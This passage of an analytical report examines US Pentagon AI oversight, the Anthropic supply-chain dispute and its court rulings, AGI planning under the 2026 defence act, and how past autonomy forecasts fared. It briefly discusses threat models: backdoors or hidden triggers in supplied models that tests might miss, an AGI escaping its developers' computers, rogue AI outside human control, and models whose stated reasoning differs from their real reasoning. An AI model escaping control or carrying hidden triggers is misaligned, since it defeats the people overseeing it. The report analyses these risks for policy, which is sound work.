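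The office for responsible AI was even smaller. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that it had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February. "Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's program for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) explains that the program is also meant to speed up adoption by giving users reasons for confidence. GAO also found, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), that the council coordinating the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In April 2026, 29 of the program's 64 tasks were still incomplete, four years after the Pentagon set them.

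GAO also asked ten military organizations about one AI project each. Nine had set up oversight bodies or taken steps to do so. However, respondents for four projects said that none of the requirements matched the principles of responsible AI, and respondents for three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. The Air Force complained that it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models. GAO acknowledged that ten projects out of 378 are too few to represent the whole Pentagon. Still, the uncertainty about monitoring is worrying because the strategy relies on learning from use in the field.

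The Pentagon agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, which were to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. But officials had told the auditors they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganization.

### The dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

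In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons on 26 February. He supported partially autonomous weapons and thought that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence, but he considered current frontier models too unreliable to power them. He said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to improve reliability. His objection to mass surveillance was mainly about civil liberties. In emails to the Pentagon, he had written that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail. His public statement contains no failure rates, so outsiders cannot judge how far the models fell short.

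The Pentagon's main argument was that officials who answer to the president and the public should choose how the armed forces use a lawful product, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* supports the government, arguing that a supplier's power to withhold a critical technology or set conditions on its use creates operational risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage.

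This argument is serious, and it doesn't depend on Claude being reliable. Directive 3000.09 already requires Pentagon officials to review the testing of most autonomous weapons, so the government could reasonably say that it had a process for deciding when a model was ready. But NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose. If so, accepting the limits would have had little immediate effect on its plans, though officials may have wanted to avoid setting a precedent for other suppliers.

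On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and announced that no military contractor could do business with it. In a memo supporting the decision, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

The two sides then fought over these technical claims in court, and two courts reached different results under different laws:

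| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law about sabotage by an "adversary" | A broader supply-chain law of 2018 |
| Result | Mostly for Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| View of the risk | No evidence that Anthropic could reach a deployed model | Anthropic shapes each new version through training |
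| View of the motive | Unlawful retaliation for public criticism | Exclusion for refusing a contract term |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not view, change or shut down models that the Pentagon was already using. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested each new version before approving it, and the government did not explain in its record why those tests would miss the dangers that Michael described. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

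Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the appeals court's reasoning. The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the law did not require bad intent. It also thought the absence of a remote off switch was irrelevant, because the Pentagon could not use models that stayed "trapped in amber" and would need new versions, whose behaviour Anthropic would again shape. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at deception and thought it did not cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on how its product is used.

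The district court has the better technical argument about models already in use, since a supplier would find it hard to sabotage a fixed model it cannot reach. The appeals court's point about later versions is stronger than it may seem, because tests can miss a hidden trigger. But that is a reason to distrust every supplier, since even one that accepts any lawful use can train a flawed model or have a spy on its staff. The Pentagon would need the same tests to find out.

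In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary almost unchecked power over contractors. Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop that 17 former officials from both parties supported the request. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

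### The case for accepting more risk

Hegseth argued for speed in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance of buying something that doesn't work well. Operational risk is the chance that people die or lose a battle, for example because a useful tool was still in testing.

The argument is strongest when the existing method is poor. Suppose soldiers using current equipment miss one incoming drone in 20, and a new system misses one in 100. It would be foolish to withhold the new system until somebody proves that it misses fewer than one in 10,000. Testers need only 59 trials without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it is better than the old equipment, or somewhat more if a few misses occur. Demanding the same very low failure rate from every system would keep soldiers dependent on equipment known to be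 worse.

Field use also produces evidence that a laboratory cannot. Operators try things that testers never thought of, and systems face real weather and jamming without testers having to arrange them. A long approval process can also leave people using an older model with faults that the supplier has already fixed in a newer one. Early release followed by close monitoring is probably the right policy for office work, where a person can check the answer and correct mistakes, and for much planning and maintenance software.

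The case is weaker for weapons, because some mistakes are irreversible. Copies of one model also share the same flaws, so an enemy who finds a pattern that fools the model can use it against every unit that has the model at the same time, whereas a tired soldier who misidentifies a vehicle makes only one mistake. Past success in the field does little to rule this out, since a competent enemy would save the trick for an important battle.

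Accepting a risk also requires some idea of its size. Even the comparison with existing equipment needs those 59 trials and an independent judge, and the 2025 cuts fell on the office that oversees such work for weapons. Fielding office software quickly and moving the spare testers to weapons would fit Hegseth's argument better than cutting the number of testers.

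## How the reviews treat artificial general intelligence

In 2017 JASON advised the Pentagon to spend little on artificial general intelligence (AGI), but in December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon's most senior officials to plan for it. Advances in AI in between explain much of the reversal. There is little public evidence of this planning so far, and the most visible change in 2026 was a new name for the Pentagon's AI office.

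### JASON's case for setting AGI aside

JASON spread its argument over several chapters, but it comes down to four premises:

1. AGI is a small part of AI research, both in researchers and in funding.
2. AGI is not advancing quickly.
3. The recent successes of AI are specific to particular tasks, so they do not amount to progress on general intelligence.
4. The military uses that the Pentagon has in mind do not depend on AGI.

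JASON concluded that the Pentagon should keep its AGI portfolio modest. It also wrote that most computer scientists considered talk of "existential threats" from AI "at best uninformed", because it came from dire predictions about AGI rather than from the fastest-advancing research.

The main evidence that successes were task-specific came from games. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, a New York Times article predicted that a computer victory over a human Go champion would be a sign of AI becoming "as good as the real thing". AlphaGo won such a match in 2016 by combining neural networks with a fast search through possible moves, without a breakthrough in general intelligence. JASON expected this pattern to continue, with people assuming that a task requires general intelligence and the supposed boundary between AI and AGI moving once a specialized program does it.

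JASON examined the "Third Offset Strategy", the Pentagon's plan at the time for staying ahead of rivals such as China and Russia, and found that none of its elements depended on AGI. These included learning systems that react faster than people, joint decisions by people and machines, and networked weapons that keep working under electronic attack. The Defense Science Board's 2016 projects are consistent with this finding, since hunting mines and predicting supply needs are bounded tasks that specialized systems can do.

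JASON did consider artificial general intelligence. Seven of its 17 briefings had general or human-level intelligence in their titles, and it admitted that a neglected field can revive without warning, as neural networks did.

Other official advice mostly agreed. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service told legislators that experts generally expected general AI to take many decades. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report* of 2021 has a short passage on "more general" AI. It said that AI had so far shown narrow and deep abilities fundamentally different from those of people, and that even the best systems lacked common sense. But it also said AI was difficult to forecast, and noted that few people five years earlier would have predicted machines that wrote almost like humans.

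Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan wrote a 2017 study for the director of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The Washington Times (2017) reported that they considered it speculative but plausible that general AI, and especially superintelligence, could threaten humanity's existence. The US government had received two opposite assessments of this risk within a year.

### What happened to the premises

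JASON's claim that AGI was a small field was true if it counted only researchers who used the label. But DeepMind, the Google laboratory behind AlphaGo, had set out from the start to build general intelligence, and JASON discussed its work under deep learning and reinforcement learning. The field is clearly no longer small. The leading AI laboratories, several of which openly aim at AGI, raised more than $120 billion in 2025, according to the figure Stanley gave Congress.

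The claim about speed had a similar weakness, because JASON treated the pace of one research community as evidence of how soon machines would become more general. In 2016 many researchers who called their subject AGI worked on "cognitive architectures", programs modelled on theories of the human mind. JASON correctly doubted that these systems were about to advance rapidly, but general abilities came instead from deep learning, which JASON considered the fastest-moving part of AI.

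JASON was also right that the successes it knew about were task-specific. A network that recognized faces could not translate a sentence. Today's large language models learn from enormous collections of text and other data, and a single model can translate, write software and answer legal questions. Stanley described AI agents on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models, that search federal law for some users and advise others on the law of armed conflict. No machine yet does everything a person can, so JASON's definition of AGI remains unmet, but the gap between specialized and general programs is now much narrower.

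JASON's report includes a photograph of a street scene in which one person plays an accordion. JASON wrote that no machine of the day could discuss whether a passer-by would put money in the musician's tip bag, but that deep learning might manage this with a large enough record of human activity. Current models that accept images can discuss such questions easily.

The tip bag test would have made a good warning sign, but JASON did not recommend revisiting the advice if a machine passed the test. Without a test chosen in advance, people can reclassify each success as ordinary AI, and then no success counts as progress towards AGI or as evidence against the forecast.

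JASON's dismissal of existential threats was the weakest step in its argument, even in 2017. The physicist Stephen Hawking had warned about "full artificial intelligence", a technology that did not yet exist. Evidence that researchers were not close to it rebuts a prediction of disaster in the next few years, but not Hawking's warning. JASON also cited no survey of computer scientists' opinions, and its sponsor had noted in the statement of work that many leading AI researchers had raised concerns. One of JASON's briefers, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, had signed the open letter that expressed them.

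JASON set the warnings aside mainly because the relevant technology was not advancing. Progress since then has removed that reason, though it doesn't prove the warnings right.

### The advice that survives

The forecast was wrong, but the advice based on it, to keep a modest AGI portfolio, was still reasonable, though partly by luck. If the Pentagon had multiplied its AGI budget in 2017, most of the money would probably have gone to people who called their work AGI, and so to the approaches that stalled. Companies funded the approach that worked.

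The advice to help people do their jobs better and to make AI more reliable has held up on sounder grounds, since it did not depend on when AGI would arrive and applies to general-purpose models as much as to specialized ones.

JASON's advice to track the fastest-moving areas of AI could have corrected the forecast if Pentagon staff watched what models could do rather than which researchers called their work AGI. This mattered because officials used such reports. A Pentagon spokesperson told Motherboard in 2017 that the department carefully considered all JASON's recommendations when deciding on research and future programs. Andrew Owen Martin, an AI analyst, went much further than JASON, telling the same reporter that AGI was as hopeless as digging a tunnel to the Moon. Officials who accepted his view would have had no reason to revisit the forecast.

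### RAND's five problems

By 2025 some defence researchers had moved from asking whether AGI was close enough to deserve attention to asking what it might do. Jim Mitre, a vice president at RAND, took this approach in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 25 March, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans, and then described the five problems.

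AGI might give one country a "wonder weapon". Mitre's example is a cyberattack that exploits so many unknown flaws in an enemy's networks that it disables the enemy's defences all at once. Such an attack would be decisive only if the victim could not retaliate by other means, and a country with nuclear missiles on submarines probably could.

AI might also shift the balance of power without producing a single decisive weapon. Mitre pointed to old contests between hiding and finding, between precision and mass, and between central and local command. If AI became very good at picking out submarines from the noise of the ocean, countries that rely on hidden submarines would lose some of their security. The countries hunting those submarines would be worse off instead if AI improved decoys faster than sensors. Nobody knows which of these will happen, so a military can't prepare just by buying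 more of what it already has.

A third danger is that AGI could act as a "malicious mentor" to people who want to build weapons of mass destruction but lack the training. Much of the relevant science is already in libraries, but AGI could also answer their follow-up questions and explain how the steps fit together.

The next problem Mitre raises is an AGI that acts for itself. A system with advanced programming skills might escape from the computers its developers run it on and operate across the internet, and governments would then face an actor with no territory or citizens.

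The race to build AGI could cause a war even if AGI never worked as hoped, because a government that believes its rival is months from a wonder weapon may consider attacking first.

Mitre recommended that officials learn what current models can do, experiment with military uses on suitable computers, and write contingency plans for events such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough. These aims can conflict, because a public search for a wonder weapon would give rivals a reason to speed up their own.

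The testimony gives no probabilities, so it is a guide to planning and not a forecast. It is useful mainly because none of the five problems requires a machine that can do everything. A model that was very good at finding software flaws but little use for most other work could still make the cyberattack possible. For defence planners, when a model reaches some dangerous ability matters more than when it qualifies as AGI.

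### Defence plans that assume slow science

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) makes a broader argument. It comes from Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons, and starts from how long defence equipment stays in service. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is supposed to serve until late in the century. Its planners had to guess what science would allow an enemy to do over that period, and their guess is safe only if science advances at roughly the speed they expected.

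Three cases are meant to show that the past pace of research no longer predicts its future pace. One is protein folding, which matters for biological weapons and defences. Accuracy on the hardest problems rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016, or about 0.8 percentage points a year. At that rate, researchers would have waited until the 2070s for the accuracy that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold soon reached. Another is materials science, where AI found nearly 400,000 new stable compounds. People had been finding about 2,500 a year and would have needed 160 years to find as many.

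The third case is weather simulation, which resembles the calculations behind many modern weapons. An AI model called FourCastNet ran 45,000 times faster than traditional methods. If computers double in speed every 18 months, hardware alone would need

$$\log_2(45{,}000) \times 1.5 \approx 15.5 \times 1.5 \approx 23 \text{ years}$$

to give the same gain.

These comparisons somewhat overstate the advance. FourCastNet's speed does not include the work of training it, and a compound that a computer predicts to be stable still has to be developed into armour. Even if the advance was much smaller than the comparisons suggest, an analyst in 2015 would have been badly wrong about all three fields.

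All three systems were specialized programs of the kind that JASON expected to matter. Such programs could make defence plans fail even without AGI, so JASON's distinction between AI and AGI was a poor guide to how much disruption the armed forces should prepare for.

Generous and colleagues expect general models to change the economics of research as well. Suppose six experts in different branches of mathematics, each earning $20,000 a month, produce one promising idea a year for breaking codes. The idea costs $1.44 million in salaries. AI agents can generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms for a few hundred dollars. If the run costs $300, each attempt costs 30 cents, and the comparison is

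$$1{,}440{,}000 \div 0.30 = 4{,}800{,}000$$

An AI attempt would be worth its price even if it were almost five million times less likely to succeed than the experts' idea. This holds only where answers are easy to check, as with code-breaking methods, which a computer can test in moments. The review also lists new ways of identifying undersea vehicles, but recorded data can only partly test these, and further testing requires a submarine at sea.

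Deterrence could fail in several ways. An enemy might stop the United States from retaliating or launch an attack that nobody could trace. AI might speed up a crisis until leaders lost control of it. A "rogue" AI outside human control might not respond to threats. The usual remedy for new weaknesses is to modify existing weapons, but even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. Generous and colleagues would prefer a wide variety of ways to strike back, though they concede that this could start an arms race.

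They want the national laboratories to run AI agents at large scale and see what threats emerge. They also propose studying rogue AI on a computer with no outside connections, and preparing teams in case a real one escapes. Their own laboratory would receive much of this work, so they have an interest in recommending it. They acknowledge that they know of no AI breakthrough that has yet undermined US military superiority. It is still worth looking for one, because a rival that found it would keep it secret.

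### The law that orders the Pentagon to plan

Congress turned such concerns into a legal duty. On 31 July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The bill defined AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. Negotiators from both houses later added a similar committee to the annual defence act, but they renamed the committee and left out the definition of AGI. The act became law on 18 December.

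Under the U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), the defence secretary had to establish the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" by 1 April 2026. Its two leaders are the Pentagon's deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The other named members are the second-ranking officers of the armed services and the National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries and the chief AI officer. These 13 officials have six duties:

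- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI
- analyse how current models, AI agents, new chips and other technology might lead to AGI
- assess how adversaries may develop and use AI, including AGI
- study how advanced AI in military networks would affect commanders
- develop a strategy for adopting it, with safeguards, resource needs and measurable goals
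- plan defences against adversaries' use of it

The final version has stronger provisions on human control than Rounds's bill. It requires the committee to consider how people could override an AI system and how commanders would keep oversight of their missions. It omits his ideas for new ways of funding AGI, such as loans and purchase commitments.

The proposal does not define artificial general intelligence, so DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* had to use a definition from the technology company IBM. This omission means officials could satisfy much of the law by describing next year's chatbots, but it also lets them start work without first settling a question that researchers have argued about for years.

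The membership list has gaps too. It omits the under secretary for policy, who must approve most autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, and the director of operational testing. It reserves no seat for an outside scientist. The secretary can partly fill these gaps by adding representatives of other Pentagon offices and of defence innovation centers.

The deputy secretary must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee then continues until the end of 2027.

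### Has the committee met?

Nobody outside the Pentagon appears to know whether the committee has been set up. *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), found no public sign by 30 June that it existed or had met, and no later record seems to have appeared. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce that it has created the committee, so silence is only weak evidence of inaction. Stanley, whose post carries a seat on the committee, mentioned neither it nor AGI in his written statement to Congress on 14 May.

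Senator Jim Banks had sought information from the Pentagon on 3 March in a letter to Hegseth, which his office published as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). He requested a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days and suggested six areas of study, all connected with China. One is whether AI could become good enough at AI research to speed up its own development and give one country a lasting lead. Another is whether the United States could detect a secret AI project from its power use, cooling or chip purchases. Intelligence agencies could investigate these specific questions, but they barely address how the Pentagon should govern its own use of advanced AI.

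Basumallik and colleagues explain how the committee could become a formality. The law requires a meeting only every three months, so the members might meet three or four times before the report is due. The committee receives no dedicated staff or budget. Busy principals may send subordinates, who can write an acceptable report but cannot settle disputes between the armed services. After January, the law sets no deliverable for the committee's last 11 months.

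The same defence act gives firmer tasks to a team that assesses AI already in use. That team must finish a standard assessment method by June 2027, and the Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as "major" if it has at least 500 users in the department each year. A very powerful model available only to a small unit could therefore fall outside this requirement, and such a model may well have few military users at first.

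### A larger proposal in the House

In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina proposed a much more detailed plan in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The amendment would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the chief AI officer, with specialist staff instead of a quarterly meeting of senior leaders.

| | Steering committee, in law | Preparedness Initiative, proposed |
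|---|---|---|
| Definition of AGI | None | AI that matches or exceeds human experts in many domains, plus internal "tiers" |
| People | Senior officials, no dedicated staff | At least half of technical staff with graduate-level AI training or equivalent experience |
| Scenarios | Forecasts over several time periods | Wargames, followed by written response plans |
| Protection of AI models | Not specified | Plans to stop rivals stealing them |
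| Lasting output | One report | Annual reports and changes to military plans |

The best idea in the proposal is the tiers, which would describe dangerous abilities such as hacking, deception and research into more powerful AI. An analyst could then report that a Chinese model had reached a certain tier without declaring that AGI had arrived. Harrigan also wanted the Pentagon to study whether it should run its own secure project to build AGI. This goes well beyond JASON's modest portfolio, though a study would not commit anyone to the project.

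It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment. Basumallik and colleagues do not mention it in their July account of AI proposals in the next defence bill, but they mainly examined versions written in committee. The amendment changes nothing at the Pentagon unless its text becomes law.

### "Super intelligence" by executive order

Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. But President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026 tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", as far as the law allows. According to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), the new terms cover the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. That definition is broad enough to include a program that predicts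 when a truck needs new brakes.

In November the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office and got a new web address, but its programs, contracts and partnerships continue as before. An earlier demotion probably affected the office's work more than the new name did. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* describes how officials moved the office from the senior leadership down to the research and development branch.

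The new vocabulary will make the subject harder to follow. JASON complained in 2017 that the term "autonomous weapons" led the public to imagine machines with wills of their own. A reader who learns that the Pentagon has fielded "super intelligence" could make a larger mistake, and anyone comparing forecasts will have to check what each official meant by the term.

The accord the White House announced on the same day may have more substance. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that six leading AI developers joined it and that a new "Super Intelligence Force" will put it into practice. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) notes that the vice president praised this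 preference for working with companies over regulating them. Such standards could change how developers test and protect the models the Pentagon buys, but only if companies that break them face some penalty, and the companies themselves would write the rules.

Section 1535 is the only one of these measures that clearly requires the Pentagon to plan for AGI, and it has not yet produced a public result.

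### Does planning for AGI get in the way?

*NDAA Bill Proposes Pentagon AI Futures Committee for AGI Preparedness*, from the news aggregator Improve the News, reports that the committee's critics think it aims too far ahead and worry about losing focus on practical AI that matters now.

Stanley's testimony supports this objection, although he did not make it himself. He said that the Pentagon's AI and data systems helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks in the 2026 campaign against Iran. That figure does not measure how many strikes hit the right targets, but it does show that commanders rely on these tools. He also warned against firing missiles worth millions of dollars at drones that cost $20,000. A policy on AGI will not make interceptors cheaper, and senior officials have limited time.

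A committee that meets four times a year with no budget can hardly take resources from other programs, and is more likely to be neglected itself. Usable tools and AGI planning have also become harder to separate, because many of the tools now run on general-purpose models that their makers keep improving. An official who decides what data a model may access, or whether a commander can override it, needs some idea of what the next model will be able to do.

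Waiting is also risky. Stanley put the normal wait for new computing infrastructure at three to five years, and changing a warhead takes longer. If AGI or something close to it arrives within that time, the Pentagon will have to respond largely with the equipment, staff and rules it is choosing now.

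## The dates the reviews gave for autonomy, and what happened

The US reviews of autonomy gave fewer checkable dates than their confident tone suggests. Where the dates can be checked, the Pentagon missed most of its older targets for getting systems into service, but some abilities that reviewers considered distant are now ordinary.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast needs an event, a date and a test for success before anyone can score it. An admiral who predicts that uncrewed ships will soon be important can claim to have been right almost whatever happens. It is much easier to judge a prediction that, by the end of 2027, the Navy will have in regular service ten ships that can cross an ocean with nobody on board, because a reader only has to count the ships.

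If the author left out the test, the scorer has to supply one. It should be close to what readers would have understood at the time, and the scorer should state it, because the result often depends on which test is used.

Probabilities make scoring more precise. If a forecaster gives an event a probability $p$, the Brier score is

$$(p - o)^2$$

where $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. For an event that does not happen, a forecaster who said 30% scores 0.09 and one who said 80% scores 0.64. The reviews mostly wrote "may" or "likely" instead, and "may" could describe either forecaster.

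Targets also need different treatment from predictions. A program's leader may set a seemingly unreachable date to make people work faster. A missed target is therefore weak evidence of how the leader judged the technology, though it does show that the work took longer than planned.

### The 2016 capability table

In 2016 the Defense Science Board classed about 40 capabilities of autonomous systems as "available today", "likely available near term" or "may be available long term". It gave no years, so readers can't tell whether any single capability arrived late, but they can check whether the near-term ones arrived before the long-term ones.

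Here are eleven of the entries, with a test for each:

| Capability | Board's label | Test | Met by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option generation | Near term | Proposes several workable plans and drops the bad ones | Yes |
| Natural language processing | Near term | Follows instructions in ordinary language | Yes |
| Obstacle avoidance | Near term | Steers around objects that are not on its map | Yes |
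| Trust calibration under defined conditions | Near term | Users know how often the system fails in its intended conditions | Partly |
| Transparent decision logic | Near term | People can see the real reasons for a decision | No, for large learned models |
| Provably correct group behaviour | Near term | A proof covers a swarm in realistic conditions | No |
| Scene understanding | Long term | Explains what is happening in an unfamiliar picture | Yes |
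| Abstraction | Long term | Works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to new cases | Yes |
| Skills transfer | Long term | Does well at tasks it was not specifically trained for | Yes |
| Navigation in dense, changing places | Long term | Drives through traffic with no person at the wheel | Partly |
| Fully adaptive coordination | Long term | A group of vehicles reorganizes itself as its mission changes | No |

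General-purpose AI models account for most of the successes. They pass JASON's street-photograph test, and one model can do many unrelated jobs. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but their operators map those cities in detail and no enemy jams the sensors. On coordination, the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) judged in January that swarming would probably require further advances in AI, communications or both.

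The two clear failures among the near-term entries concern transparency and swarms. Many models now write out their reasoning, but what they write is not always what produced the answer. An old program made of explicit rules would easily pass the transparency test but fail most of the others. Mathematicians can prove that simple simulated robots will gather or keep apart if they follow fixed rules, but a real swarm has to cope with wind, jamming and broken motors, and may have a neural network on every aircraft.

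Comparing each of the six near-term entries with each of the five long-term ones gives 30 pairs. On this selection, the board's order was wrong more often than right, because the long-term capability is further along in 11 pairs and the near-term one in seven. The other 12 pairs are ties.

All 11 pairs the board got wrong include at least one of the three entries about assurance: trust calibration, transparent logic and provable group behaviour. Without those three, the board got six pairs right and none wrong, with nine ties. Assurance therefore came late relative to the other entries. Choosing different entries would change the numbers but probably not this pattern, because the assurance entries are so far behind.

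It is harder to prove that reasoning came early, because ten years might count as "long term". But the wording suggests that the board would have been surprised. The board called general intelligence a "long-term AI problem" that nobody needed to solve to build valuable applications, and wrote only that abstraction "may" become available.

The two errors probably have the same cause. Another of the board's near-term entries was "explicit and testable knowledge representation", which means storing information in a form that people can read and check. Engineers instead achieved abstraction with very large neural networks, which spread information over billions of numbers. If they had achieved it through explicit representation, transparency would have come first.

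Some entries are too vague to score. A chatbot can write a kind reply to a grieving soldier, but whether this counts as "empathy" depends on the definition. The same goes for "judgment, intuition" and "culturally informed, values-based reasoning".

Even "available today" could mislead. The board put object recognition in that group, and in 2016 it was available for users whom nobody was trying to fool, but armies usually have opponents who try to deceive them. JASON's report, published seven months later, included a photograph that a neural network identified as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After researchers added faint noise calculated to mislead the network, it identified the animal as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although people could see no difference.

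### Claims that came with dates

| Claim or target | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Congress: one-third of deep-strike aircraft uncrewed | 2010 | Missed |
| Congress: one-third of ground combat vehicles uncrewed | 2015 | Missed |
| Defense Science Board: partly self-driving cars in large numbers | 2017 | Missed, unless driver assistance counts |
| National Security Commission on AI: Pentagon "AI-ready" | 2025 | Mostly missed |
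| Replicator: multiple thousands of drones fielded | August 2025 | Missed |
| JASON: at least a decade of work on self-driving military vehicles | Not before January 2027 | Holding |
| AI strategy: first demonstrations of seven projects | 9 July 2026 | Met by some, unknown for others |
| AI strategy: new models available within 30 days | From 2026 | No public record |

Whether the prediction about cars came true depends on what counts as a car that drives itself. Citing the Boston Consulting Group, the Defense Science Board expected the first cars able to drive themselves in limited circumstances, such as traffic jams in good weather, to go on sale in 2016, and thought large numbers of them might be in use a year later. By 2016, Tesla was already selling cars that could steer themselves on a highway while the driver watched. If those count, the prediction was roughly right. But most readers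 would expect a car that "drives itself" to let the driver look away. Honda introduced the first such car in 2021 and leased out only 100 of them, in Japan.

The board also quoted a projection that the market for autonomous vehicles would be worth $42 billion in 2025. That projection could now look far too high or far too low, depending on whether the market includes cruise control that keeps to a lane.

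JASON's forecast concerned autonomous ground vehicles for combat support or military logistics, not civilian cars. It said that developing them would take at least a decade of challenging work, so it would have failed only if armies had fielded such vehicles before January 2027. With a few weeks to go, it looks safe. It would also hold if the work took 40 years, so JASON deserves only modest credit for the date. Its reasoning was better, because JASON expected the hard part to be a long list of slightly unusual situations, and such situations still confine driverless taxis to carefully chosen areas.

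The Pentagon's roadmaps for unmanned systems are hard to score because they look so far ahead. The edition published in 2018 covers 2017 to 2042, so its more distant goals can't be judged for many years. Congress set bolder goals for aircraft and ground vehicles in the defence act for fiscal year 2001, shown at the top of the table. The armed forces fell far short of the goal for ground vehicles, even though the law required only "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", not autonomy.

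In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI called for the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025, meaning that troops should have basic digital skills and the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout training and operations. Many staff got the software just before the deadline, when the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025, but the skills were not in place by then. By May 2026 the Pentagon had trained more than 30,000 people, according to Stanley, equal to only about 2.5% of the platform's 1.2 million users. Funding also fell short, with a Pentagon AI budget request for 2025 of $1.8 billion, against the $8 billion that the commission had wanted for research and development.

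The commission was giving advice, so these misses reflect the government's choices as much as the commissioners' judgment.

### Replicator

Replicator is the best test case because its leaders announced how many systems they would field and by when. On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, promised to field multiple thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The systems had to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough for commanders to accept losing many of them. The Pentagon wanted to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles, and to make an enemy spend an expensive interceptor on each cheap drone.

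In October 2023, soon after the launch, the military analyst Bill Greenwalt told a House committee that the Pentagon's buying system was "simply not capable" of meeting such a timetable, except in very limited circumstances and outside the normal budget rules.

The deadline passed in August 2025 with only hundreds of drones delivered. The exact number is classified (The Washington Times, 2025), so the evidence comes from what officials have told reporters and said at public events. The Congressional Research Service attributes "hundreds" to one former official. The magazine Responsible Statecraft later presented the figure as the Service's own finding, which makes it seem more certain than it is. But several current and former officials gave DefenseScoop (2025) similar accounts, and nobody in the government has published a higher number.

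"Hundreds" means at most 999 and "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, so Replicator delivered less than half the number it aimed for.

Its supporters judge it by a different standard. In *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, Maher (2025) reported that T.S. Allen, who had directed the project until a few months before the deadline, said his team had delivered hundreds of drones and the goal had been on track when he left. According to the trade outlet MeriTalk, the Pentagon had put thousands more on contract. But Hicks had promised to field the drones, not just order them.

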